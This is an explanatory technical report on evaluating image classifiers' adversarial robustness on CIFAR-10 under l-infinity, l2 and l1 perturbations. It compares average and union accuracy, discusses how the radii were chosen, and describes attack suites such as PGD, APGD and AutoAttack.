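# Adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 across the l-infinity, l1 and l2 norms: how averages are reported and what they conceal

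## Adversarial perturbations, norms and the accuracy figures reported on CIFAR-10

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Adversarial robustness is the extent to which its labels stay correct when someone deliberately makes small changes to the pictures to cause errors. Researchers often test this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and measure the size of the changes using one or more of the l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms. A model tested under all three norms has three accuracies under attack, which makes it hard to rank against other models. Papers therefore tend to add a single figure, either the average of the three accuracies or the share of images classified correctly under every attack. These two figures can rank the same models differently.

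### The images and the perturbations

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 images in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The test set has exactly 1,000 images of each class, so random guessing gets about 10% right. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers in total. The files store each number as a byte, from 0 to 255. Work on robustness mostly rescales the numbers to between 0 and 1, so one step in the stored value becomes 1/255, or about 0.004.

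A CIFAR-10 image is a point x with 3,072 coordinates, and a perturbation is a list δ of 3,072 numbers to add to it. The sum x + δ must also be an image, so every coordinate must stay between 0 and 1. The perturbation is adversarial if the classifier gets x + δ wrong but a person would still see the same object.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that changes people hardly notice can make deep networks misclassify images. They chose a wrong label and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest δ that produced it. In one figure, the network labels a whole column of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after such changes. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on pixels that run from 0 to 1) left the images barely readable, but the classifier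 still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced the targeted networks' accuracy to zero.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example as an altered image that is very close to the original but that the network misclassifies. This definition doesn't specify how to measure the distance between the two images.

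### Three ways to measure a change

The usual answer is a family of norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula, here for a perturbation δ with n entries:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The lp norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1, and the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, when p = 2. As p grows, the largest change has more influence on the norm, and in the limit the l-infinity norm is the size of that change.

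Take a perturbation with four entries, δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0).

- l-infinity: the largest absolute entry, 0.4.
- l2: √(0.09 + 0.16) = √0.25 = 0.5.
- l1: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

Spreading the same total evenly, as (0.175, 0.175, 0.175, 0.175), keeps the l1 norm at 0.7 but lowers the l2 norm to 0.35 and the l-infinity norm to 0.175. Spreading a change out makes it smaller in l2 and smaller still in l-infinity, without changing its l1 norm.

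Each norm limits the attacker differently. An l-infinity limit allows changes to all 3,072 values in an image, as long as no single value changes much. An l1 limit caps the total change, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few values and change those completely. An l2 limit caps the sum of the squared changes. Doubling the change to one value quadruples its contribution to that sum, so large isolated changes are possible but use up much of the limit, while small widespread ones use fairly little.

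The differences between the norms are much larger for an image of realistic size. Suppose one attacker adds 0.01 to every number in a CIFAR-10 image, producing a faint haze, and another changes a single number from 0 to 1, producing a dot of colour. The haze has an l-infinity norm of 0.01, an l2 norm of about 0.55 and an l1 norm of 30.72. The dot has a norm of 1 in all three. The dot is a hundred times as large as the haze in l-infinity, but the haze is about thirty times as large as the dot in l1.

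Carlini and Wagner listed l2, l-infinity and "l0", the number of pixels changed, as the widely used measures, but not l1. The l1 norm serves a similar purpose to l0 in later work. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, preferred it because an l1 attacker is strictly stronger than an l0 attacker with the same budget. Each value in the image can change by at most 1, so a perturbation that changes at most twelve values has an l1 norm of at most 12. An attacker with an l1 budget of 12 can therefore use every such perturbation and many others.

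None of these norms is the right one in any deep sense. Carlini and Wagner say outright that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to pick a best one. What a norm does provide is a precise rule about what the attacker may do. One fixes a radius, written ε, and allows every perturbation whose norm is at most ε. The set of these perturbations is the lp ball:

$$B_p(\epsilon) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

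The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make, which can be one ball or a union of several. On CIFAR-10 the usual radii are 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. Researchers intend these to be small enough that the picture's true label never changes.

### Four accuracy figures

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the model classifies correctly.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, in one norm and at a stated radius. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) count an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Researchers can't check this directly, because the set contains infinitely many perturbations and the exact computation is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible at scale) even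 for networks with a single layer. They instead run attacks, now often a fixed set of four called AutoAttack, and count the images that the model classifies correctly under all of them. The published number is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. An image that the model misclassifies without any perturbation counts as a failure in every norm, because every allowed set includes the zero perturbation, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same images.

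Average accuracy is the mean of the robust accuracies in the norms tested. Clean accuracy is not part of it unless a paper says so. Union accuracy is the share of test images that survive the attacks in every norm tested. To put the two side by side, let $s_p(i)$ be 1 if image i survives in norm p and 0 if it fails, with N images and three norms:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{p}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_p(i), \qquad \text{union} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{p}\, s_p(i)$$

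The name "union" refers to the union of the three balls, from which the attacker may draw any perturbation, including from a different ball for each image. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined both the union and average measures, using error rates rather than accuracies. They thought the average showed most clearly how robustness in one norm trades off against robustness in another, but was not the most appropriate measure for security, because an attacker will use any perturbation that works.

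Five invented images are enough to show all the figures at once.

| Image | Unperturbed | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | All three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | correct | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| Frog | correct | survives | survives | fails | fails |
| Cat | correct | fails | survives | survives | fails |
| Truck | correct | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Deer | wrong | fails | fails | fails | fails |
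| **Share** | **80%** | **40%** | **60%** | **40%** | **20%** |

Clean accuracy is 80%. The robust accuracies are 40%, 60% and 40%, which average 46.7%. Union accuracy is 20%, because only the ship is classified correctly under all three attacks. The frog and the cat are each classified correctly under two of the three, which raises the average but not the union accuracy.

If the frog had survived in l1 and the cat had failed there, l1 accuracy would still be 40% and the average would still be 46.7%. Union accuracy, though, would double to 40%, because the ship and the frog would both survive in all three norms. Union accuracy therefore can't exceed the lowest of the three accuracies, but calculating it exactly requires the results for each image. Maini and colleagues calculate it by taking the worst result over all attacks for each image.

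### Training against perturbations, and the move to several norms

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images instead of clean ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

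θ is the network's parameters, y is the correct label of x, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the labelled images are drawn. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and S is the threat model. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that produces the highest loss while the network is held fixed. In the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts θ to make that highest loss small on average.

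Each training step runs a few rounds of projected gradient descent (PGD) on a batch of images. Each round moves an image in the direction that raises the loss and, if the image leaves the ball, projects it back in. The network then learns from the perturbed images as if they were ordinary ones. Danskin's theorem implies that this update lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their experiments.

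On CIFAR-10, their larger network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training in l-infinity, with a radius of 8/255, gave 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. They called this result significant but still far from satisfactory.

The formula does not cover perturbations outside S, and this limitation proved important. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained a mid-sized network (ResNet-18) against one norm at a time, then attacked each resulting model in all three norms at the usual radii. All values are percentages.

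| Trained against | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 38.0 | 6.3 |
| l2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 40.5 | 20.9 |
| l1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 48.8 | 22.1 |

The network trained in l-infinity classifies nearly half of the test images correctly under l-infinity attack but only about one in sixteen under l1 attack, perhaps because it trained only on faint changes spread over the whole picture, while the l1 attack makes a few drastic ones. Maini and colleagues had found the same pattern with a different set of attacks, reporting 50.7% accuracy in l-infinity and 16.0% in l1. Robustness carries over better to l2, which Croce and Hein describe as an intermediate case between the other two norms. Accuracies in different norms do not share a common scale, so the high l2 figures call for some caution. The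 l-infinity network scores better in l2 than in its own norm, probably more because the l2 radius is small than because the network is especially robust to l2 attacks.

This is a problem for anyone defending a real system, because an attacker has no reason to keep to the norm that the defender trained for. Researchers are therefore interested in models that are robust in all three norms at once. The only change to the formula is that S becomes the union of the three balls, but the new problem is harder to solve, partly because increasing robustness in one norm can reduce it in another.

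The choice of summary matters when comparing the networks in the table trained in l-infinity and in l2. Their average accuracies are close, at 38.0% and 40.5%, but their union accuracies are 6.3% and 20.9%. An attacker who can choose among the norms therefore leaves the l2 network with more than three times as many correct answers as the l-infinity network.

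## How the three perturbation sizes are chosen and how the norm balls overlap

Robust accuracy in each norm depends on the chosen radius. A larger radius gives the attacker more possible perturbations, which lowers accuracy in that norm and therefore the average across norms. The papers that set the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1 contain very little explanation of these choices.

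### Where the radii come from

In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh were still using smaller radii on CIFAR-10, 4/255 in l-infinity and 2000/255 (about 7.84) in l1, and did not test l2. Both radii are round numbers on the byte scale, where the l-infinity limit is four steps for any one value and the l1 limit is 2,000 steps in total.

Maini and colleagues added l2 and enlarged the other two balls, to 0.03 in l-infinity and 12 in l1. They note that their perturbation regions are strictly larger than the earlier ones but don't explain why they wanted larger ones. Croce and Hein kept 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1 but raised l-infinity by about 5%, from 0.03 to 8/255, the radius that Mądry and colleagues had used in 2017. In *RAMP*, which presents a training method of the same name for several norms, Jiang and Singh (2024) call these three radii standard and cite Tramèr and Boneh for them, although that paper uses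 smaller radii in two of the norms and gives none for the third.

| Paper | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Reason given with the radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | 4/255 (0.0157) | not tested | 2000/255 (7.84) | none |
| Maini and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.5 | 12 | none |
| Croce and Hein | 8/255 (0.0314) | 0.5 | 12 | common use |
| Jiang and Singh | 8/255 (0.0314) | 0.5 | 12 | standard values |

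The usual radii seem to have become a convention over about three years, so nobody chose them to make the three norms equally hard. That doesn't make them bad choices, and a shared convention is useful.

### What the three balls cover

If one ball contained another, the inner norm would add nothing to the union, because the attacker could find every inner perturbation in the outer ball. At the usual radii this never happens, as four perturbations show:

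- Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the l-infinity limit, but has an l2 norm of 1.74 and an l1 norm of 96.4.
- Changing twelve values from 0 to 1 stays within the l1 limit, but has an l2 norm of 3.46 and an l-infinity norm of 1.
- Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the l2 limit, but is sixteen times too large for l-infinity.
- Changing every value by 0.009 also stays within the l2 limit, but has an l1 norm of 27.6.

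The l1 and l-infinity balls might still cover the l2 ball between them. Croce and Hein give a formula for the largest l2 ball that fits inside the union of the other two, where d is the number of values in the image:

$$r_{\text{union}} = \sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} = \sqrt{0.00098 + 0.04665} \approx 0.22$$

The perturbation with the smallest l2 norm outside both the l-infinity and l1 balls changes one value by slightly more than 8/255, which takes it out of the l-infinity ball. The other 3,071 values share the rest of the l1 budget, at about 0.0039 each, or one step on the 0–255 pixel scale. The l2 norm of this perturbation is 0.22, well below the l2 radius of 0.5, so a model that is robust in l1 and l-infinity could still fail the l2 test.

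That conclusion changes for an affine classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The relevant set is then the convex hull of the two balls, which contains every weighted average of an l1 perturbation and an l-infinity perturbation. The perturbation just described is one such average, with weight one tenth on an l1 perturbation that changes a single value by 0.32 and nine tenths on an l-infinity perturbation that changes the other values by 0.0043. The resulting change in an affine score is the same weighted average of the changes the two perturbations cause separately, so it can't be larger than the larger of those two changes. So if no perturbation in either ball changes the label, none in the hull does.

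The hull holds a much larger l2 ball than the union does. For l2, the theorem that Croce and Hein use reads

$$r_{\text{hull}} = \frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}}$$

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. At the usual radii that ratio is 12 × 255/8 = 382.5, so α is 0.5 and the radius is 12/√382.25, or about 0.614. (Croce and Hein print 0.6178, slightly more than their formula gives.) The ratio has a concrete meaning. An attacker who changes 382 values by 8/255 each reaches the l-infinity limit and spends almost the whole l1 budget, 11.98 out of 12. The l2 norm of that change is 0.613, and the edge of the hull comes closest to the original image at about this point.

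There is also a short algebraic route to nearly the same number. Let w be the classifier's weights and m its margin, the amount by which the score must move before the label changes. The l1 attacker can move the score by at most ε₁ max|wᵢ|, and the l-infinity attacker by at most ε∞ Σ|wᵢ|. If the margin exceeds both, then

$$\|w\|_2^2 = \sum_i |w_i|^2 \;\le\; \max_i |w_i| \cdot \sum_i |w_i| \;<\; \frac{m^2}{\epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty}$$

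An l2 attacker with radius ε₂ can move the score by at most ε₂‖w‖₂. If an affine classifier passes the l1 and l-infinity tests, this stays below m as long as ε₂ is no more than √(ε₁ε∞) = 0.6136. The usual l2 radius is 0.5, so the classifier also passes the l2 test.

### A rule of thumb for networks

A ReLU network, the most common kind, is affine only within separate regions of the input space, and its weights differ from one region to the next. A mixture of two perturbations can land in a different region from either perturbation, and then the argument no longer holds. Croce and Hein therefore offer the hull radius as a conjecture and a rule of thumb for networks. Several experiments are relevant to this conjecture.

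Tramèr and Boneh came closest to testing the hull directly. They built an attacker that can mix l1 and l-infinity perturbations in any proportion, which covers the convex hull of the two balls, and proved that this attacker gains nothing against a linear classifier over one that must pick a single ball. A network trained on both norms at their smaller radii classified 61.1% of 1,000 test images correctly when the attacker had to pick one ball for each image, and 58.0% when it could mix. They interpret this as a sign that the network behaves almost linearly near the data. That seems fair, though the mixing attack succeeded on 31 more images.

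Croce and Hein varied the l1 and l-infinity radii together, keeping their product fixed. This held the hull radius at about 0.62 while the radius from the union formula ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. For each pair, they briefly retrained the same l-infinity-robust network and measured its accuracy under l2 attacks of increasing size. The accuracy curves were similar for every pair, as expected if l2 robustness depends on the hull rather than the union.

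They also recorded which norm supplied the most damaging perturbation while a network trained against all three. It was usually l-infinity, three to four times less often l1, and almost never l2. Their training method, E-AT, attacks only in l1 and l-infinity. An E-AT network still reached 66.4% in l2, compared with 68.7% for the same architecture trained on l2 alone.

To get the best results from two of their comparison methods, Maini and colleagues reduced the l2 radius to 0.3 during training but kept it at 0.5 for testing. One of the resulting networks scored 65.0% in l2 at the test radius of 0.5, compared with 61.6% for a network trained only on l2 at 0.5.

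### What the l2 column does to the average

A third of the weight in the average thus goes to l2, which is rarely the weakest norm at these radii. In Croce and Hein's main comparison of eight versions of one network, accuracy is highest in l2 for all eight. There are exceptions elsewhere, such as an l1-trained network in Maini and colleagues that scored 0.0% in l2 and 0.2% in l-infinity, but that network had hardly any robustness overall.

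The next table recalculates Croce and Hein's averages without l2. The first three rows are the single-norm networks from the previous section. The other rows are networks trained for several norms: SAT picks a norm at random for each batch, AVG trains on all three attacks, MAX trains on the worst of the three, and MSD chooses the worst norm at every step of the attack. Values are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

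| Training | Average of three | Average without l2 | Union | Largest possible rise in union without l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 38.0 | 27.2 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| l2 only | 40.5 | 26.3 | 20.9 | 4.4 |
| l1 only | 48.8 | 40.8 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| SAT | 54.2 | 47.4 | 40.4 | 0.3 |
| AVG | 53.8 | 46.5 | 40.1 | 0.7 |
| MAX | 53.4 | 47.2 | 44.0 | 1.7 |
| MSD | 53.4 | 47.2 | 43.9 | 1.0 |
| E-AT | 54.2 | 48.0 | 42.4 | 0.6 |

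The last column is an upper bound: the gap between the published union and the lower of the l-infinity and l1 accuracies.

For the five multi-norm methods, removing the l2 test lowers the average by more than six points but could raise the union by at most 1.7 points, because very few images fail the l2 test and pass the other two. For the network trained only on l2, removing the test lowers the average by 14 points.

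Including l2 raises the average by different amounts for different models, which can change their ranking. With l2 included, AVG is 0.4 points ahead of MAX. Without it, AVG is 0.7 points behind MAX and has the lowest average of the five. The l-infinity and l2 networks also change places. These gaps are narrow, and Jiang and Singh report standard deviations of up to 1.2 points between repeated runs in a single norm, so the change of order is stronger evidence that the ranking is fragile than that one method is better.

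Among the five methods, l2 accuracy also follows clean accuracy closely. AVG and SAT have the highest clean accuracy (84.6% and 83.9%) and the highest l2 accuracy (68.4% and 68.0%). The other three range from 80.4% to 81.9% on clean images and from 65.9% to 66.4% under l2 attacks. Five methods are a small sample, but a small l2 radius would produce this pattern, because a weak attack leaves most correct predictions unchanged. To that extent, the average partly reflects clean accuracy, even though its formula doesn't include it.

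### The radii decide which norm is weakest

At the usual radii, all five multi-norm methods have their lowest robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks. This result depends on the choice of 8/255 as much as on the networks. Jiang and Singh trained and tested E-AT at four other l-infinity radii, with l2 fixed at 0.5 and l1 at 12. The 8/255 row in the table below comes from Croce and Hein, who used a slightly lighter set of attacks. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

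| l-infinity radius | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union | Hull's l2 radius | Share of clean-correct images surviving l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 87.2 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 0.31 | 73.5% |
| 4/255 | 86.8 | 58.9 | 66.4 | 54.6 | 53.7 | 0.43 | 76.5% |
| 8/255 | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 0.61 | 81.1% |
| 12/255 | 77.5 | 28.8 | 64.0 | 50.1 | 28.7 | 0.75 | 82.6% |
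| 16/255 | 69.4 | 18.8 | 58.7 | 47.7 | 18.7 | 0.87 | 84.6% |

Somewhere between l-infinity radii of 4/255 and 8/255, the norm with the lowest accuracy changes from l1 to l-infinity. At 2/255, l1 accuracy and union accuracy are both 55.4%, so, to within rounding, every image classified correctly under the l1 attack was also classified correctly under the other two. The two accuracies are also equal at these radii for Jiang and Singh's networks trained with MAX (56.4%) and RAMP (59.1%). At the other end of the table, l-infinity accuracy almost entirely determines union accuracy.

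At an l-infinity radius of 2/255, l2 accuracy is the middle value of the three, and removing it would leave E-AT's average unchanged at 64.3%. The inflation described above therefore comes from the usual radii, not from including l2 as such. At an l2 radius of 1.5, far outside the hull, l2 accuracy becomes the lowest of the three.

These results also test the hull rule beyond the l2 radius it covers. With l-infinity at 2/255, the ratio ε₁/ε∞ is 1,530 and the hull contains an l2 ball of radius 12/√1530, about 0.31, which is smaller than the l2 test radius of 0.5. E-AT never trains on l2 attacks, yet it scored 64.1% on this test, slightly more than the 63.6% of MAX, which does. An affine classifier is safe up to the hull radius, and a network's robustness evidently doesn't collapse just beyond it.

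The last column counts only the images that each network classifies correctly before any attack. As the hull radius grows from 0.31 to 0.87, the share of those images that survive the l2 attack rises from 73.5% to 84.6% without falling at any point. This is roughly what the hull rule would predict if its effect is gradual. The support is weak, because training against larger l-infinity perturbations might raise l2 robustness for other reasons, and the table can't separate the two explanations.

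Changing the l1 radius can change the average without changing which norm is weakest. When Jiang and Singh raised it from 6 to 18 and kept the other radii at their usual values, E-AT's l1 accuracy fell from 63.9% to 44.3%. Its average fell from 58.3% to 50.0%, while its union accuracy fell less, from 42.8% to 38.0%. An author could therefore raise or lower the average by about eight points by choosing a different l1 radius.

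### Why equal weights are a choice

Averaging the three accuracies gives a point of l2 accuracy the same weight as a point of l-infinity accuracy. That would be natural if the radii made the three attacks equally difficult, but there is no common unit for checking this. Converting an l-infinity radius into an l1 radius requires knowing how the perturbation is spread across the image. A change of 8/255 has an l1 norm of 96.4 if it is applied to every value in the image and 0.03 if it is applied to only one.

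In 3,072 dimensions, the volume of a norm ball is a poor guide to how many images an attack will break. Jiang and Singh use volume to decide which two attacks are strongest, on the grounds that a larger ball gives the attacker more room to search, and they name l-infinity and l1 as the pair at the usual radii. The standard volume formulas give l-infinity and l2 instead. A cube with the same volume as the l-infinity ball has sides of 0.063, compared with 0.037 for the l2 ball and 0.021 for the l1 ball. Although the l1 ball is the smallest of the three, l1 attacks do more damage than l2 attacks to every multi-norm network in the tables above.

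On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, Croce and Hein do give reasons for an l2 radius. They chose 2 because robust accuracy there was still reasonable, around 40%, which keeps the test informative, and because the hull of their l1 and l-infinity balls contains an l2 ball of almost exactly that radius. Neither reason makes the norms equally difficult, and on CIFAR-10 the second would give an l2 radius of 0.61 instead of 0.5. One could also adjust the radii until a reference model scored the same in all three norms, but the result would then depend on the model chosen. Equal weights may still be the simplest convention, but the radii determine how much each norm actually affects the average, and the reported average doesn't show this.

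### What the pixel range does to the l1 ball

The nominal l1 radius also overstates what the attacker can do. At a corner of the l1 ball, the whole budget of 12 goes to one value, but image values range from 0 to 1, so none can change by more than 1, and a mid-grey value of 0.5 can change by only 0.5. The attacker has to change at least 12 values to use the full budget, or at least 24 in a mid-grey area. The limited range restricts the other two norms less. The l2 budget lets one value change by at most 0.5, which always fits in at least one direction, and the l-infinity change of 8/255 runs into the limit only where the image is nearly black or nearly white.

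Attacks have to account for the limited range of pixel values. Tramèr and Boneh's l1 attack skips any value already at its limit in the direction of the attack. Maini and colleagues do much the same, because PGD can otherwise get stuck pushing the same value out of range.

The pixel range also weakens the hull argument, even for affine classifiers, because the theorem depends on those unreachable corners. Suppose a nearly white picture has 3,071 values at 253 on the byte scale and one at 192. An affine classifier gives the 192 a weight of 57 and every other value a weight of 1, and its label changes if the score rises by 30. Within the pixel range, the l1 attacker can raise the score by at most 25.8 and the l-infinity attacker by at most 25.9, so the classifier is robust to both. But a change that turns the whole picture white has an l2 norm just under 0.5 and raises the score by 38.2, which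 changes the label. The example is contrived, and E-AT's l2 results suggest that such cases are uncommon in practice, but passing the l1 and l-infinity tests on real images does not guarantee passing the l2 test, whatever the hull radius.

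## How robust accuracy is measured in each norm

The radii determine which perturbations an attacker may use, but measured robust accuracy also depends on how well the attack searches among them. Researchers have had fairly reliable attacks for l-infinity and l2 since 2020. Attacks for l1 were slower to improve, so some published l1 accuracies were far too high.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

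PGD, the attack inside adversarial training, also serves as a test of a finished network. On one image it works as follows:

1. Start from the image itself or from a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is a list of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one value in the image increases.
3. Take a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
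4. If the perturbation is now larger than the radius, replace it with the nearest one inside the ball, and keep every image value between 0 and 1.
5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out. The attack succeeds if the network misclassifies the resulting image.

The direction that increases the loss fastest depends on the norm, because the norm determines how long a step is. PGD treats the loss as linear near the current image and, among all steps v of norm 1, picks the one with the largest dot product v·g, where g is the gradient of the loss. Tramèr and Boneh give the solution for each norm. The table shows this solution for a gradient with four entries, followed by the projection of an oversized perturbation back into a small ball.

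| Norm | Step direction | Step for g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, 0) | Projection | Result for (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | the sign of each entry | (1, −1, 1, 0) | cut each entry back to the radius, here 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 0) |
| l2 | the gradient divided by its length | (0.88, −0.44, 0.15, 0) | shrink all entries by one factor, here to length 0.5 | (0.42, −0.25, 0.08, 0) |
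| l1 | the largest entry alone | (1, 0, 0, 0) | take the same amount off each entry, stopping at zero, until the total is 0.6 | (0.4, −0.2, 0, 0) |

Each step of the attack in the l1 row changes a single value, and no value can change by more than 1. Ten steps from the original image therefore produce an l1 distance of at most 10, so the attack can't reach the usual budget of 12.

### From PGD to AutoAttack

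In ordinary PGD, the user chooses the step size, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point to two further weaknesses. The loss tends to level off after a few steps, however many remain, and the attack doesn't adjust when progress stops.

Their replacement, APGD, starts with a step size of twice the radius and checks progress at fixed checkpoints, which fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far. This lets APGD explore the ball with long steps early on,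 then refine the best point with shorter ones.

The loss can fail too. PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. When p is extremely close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic and the attack has no direction to follow. A network can reach this state just by multiplying all its output scores by a large constant, which changes none of its labels. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein only had to divide the scores by a constant to make PGD far more effective. They propose a loss that ignores such scaling, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

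$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z are the output scores, y is the correct label, and π₁ and π₃ mark the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Scores of 1,000, 600 and 200 give the same loss, but the cross-entropy gradient would vanish.

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.8% under the fixed-step version of PGD that most often performed best, and 54.0% under APGD. With the DLR loss, the figures were 50.5% and 48.5%. The choice of loss therefore mattered more than the step rule in l-infinity, but it made little difference in l2.

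AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two attacks of a different kind:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong label. It runs once for each of nine labels, which on CIFAR-10 covers every wrong answer.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius. It also tries nine target labels.
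- Square Attack, which makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

AutoAttack needs no tuning for each new network, so researchers cannot make their own defence look stronger by tuning the attack poorly. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest attack possible.

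### Why a measured accuracy is an upper bound

A successful attack proves that an image isn't robust, since anyone can check that the perturbation lies in the ball and that the label is wrong. A failed attack proves nothing. The survivors of a test are the truly robust images plus those for which the attack missed a perturbation that exists:

measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of images the attack missed

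Adding an attack to the test can shrink the missed share but can't increase it. (A different attack run on its own may of course do worse.)

A single attack can miss a very large share of the inputs that other attacks break. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) tests a network by Xiao and colleagues that has 79.4% clean accuracy. Under l1 attack, FAB alone lowered accuracy only to 78.6%. The two APGD versions lowered it to 32.2% and 33.4%, Square Attack to 20.2%, and the four together to 16.9%. The network's gradients give an attack little useful information, a problem known as gradient masking or obfuscation, and Square Attack is the only one of the four that doesn't use gradients.

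Tramèr and Boneh traced one case of masking to its cause. A network trained in l-infinity on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had learned first-layer filters that output zero until a pixel exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of exactly 0, so these filters have no gradient there. An l2 or l1 attacker can raise a pixel above 0.3, but the gradient doesn't indicate which pixel to raise. In l2, the network kept 78.1% accuracy against PGD but only 14.0% against an attack that uses just the network's decisions. The average over the three norms was 38.2% with all attacks, and would have been about 78.7% with gradient attacks alone.

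No single attack is reliable on every network. In l1, the Pointwise Attack, another gradient-free method, reduced accuracy on this digit network to 15.0%, compared with 66.9% for Tramèr and Boneh's own gradient attack. On their l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network, the Pointwise Attack reduced accuracy only to 52.7%, compared with 19.4% for the gradient attack.

AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy as well. For the l1-trained network in *Mind the Box*, robust accuracy was 60.3% under AutoAttack and 59.7% under five attacks from outside the ensemble combined. The outside attacks found slightly more failures on four of the twelve networks, and AutoAttack found at least as many on the other eight. To account for such cases, RobustBench lists the best known accuracy of each defence beside the AutoAttack figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically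 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

On networks with ordinary adversarial training, the two APGD versions find nearly all the successful attacks that the full l1 ensemble finds. On both of Maini and colleagues' networks, they gave the same robust accuracy as the ensemble, to the decimal. On Xiao and colleagues' network, they gave 27.2%, ten points higher than the ensemble. Croce and Hein (2022) used a lighter test, APGD alone, for their multi-norm comparison. This is reasonable for the networks they compared but would be risky for an unfamiliar kind of defence.

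### Why l1 accuracy stayed too high for longest

By 2018 PGD had a standard form in l-infinity and l2 but not in l1, because the textbook l1 step changes only one value at a time. In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh introduced a sparse l1 attack called SLIDE, which changes all the values with the largest gradients at once, by default the top 1%, or about 31 values. Maini and colleagues used a similar attack the following year. For a gradient-free check, both papers used the Pointwise Attack, which was designed for l0.

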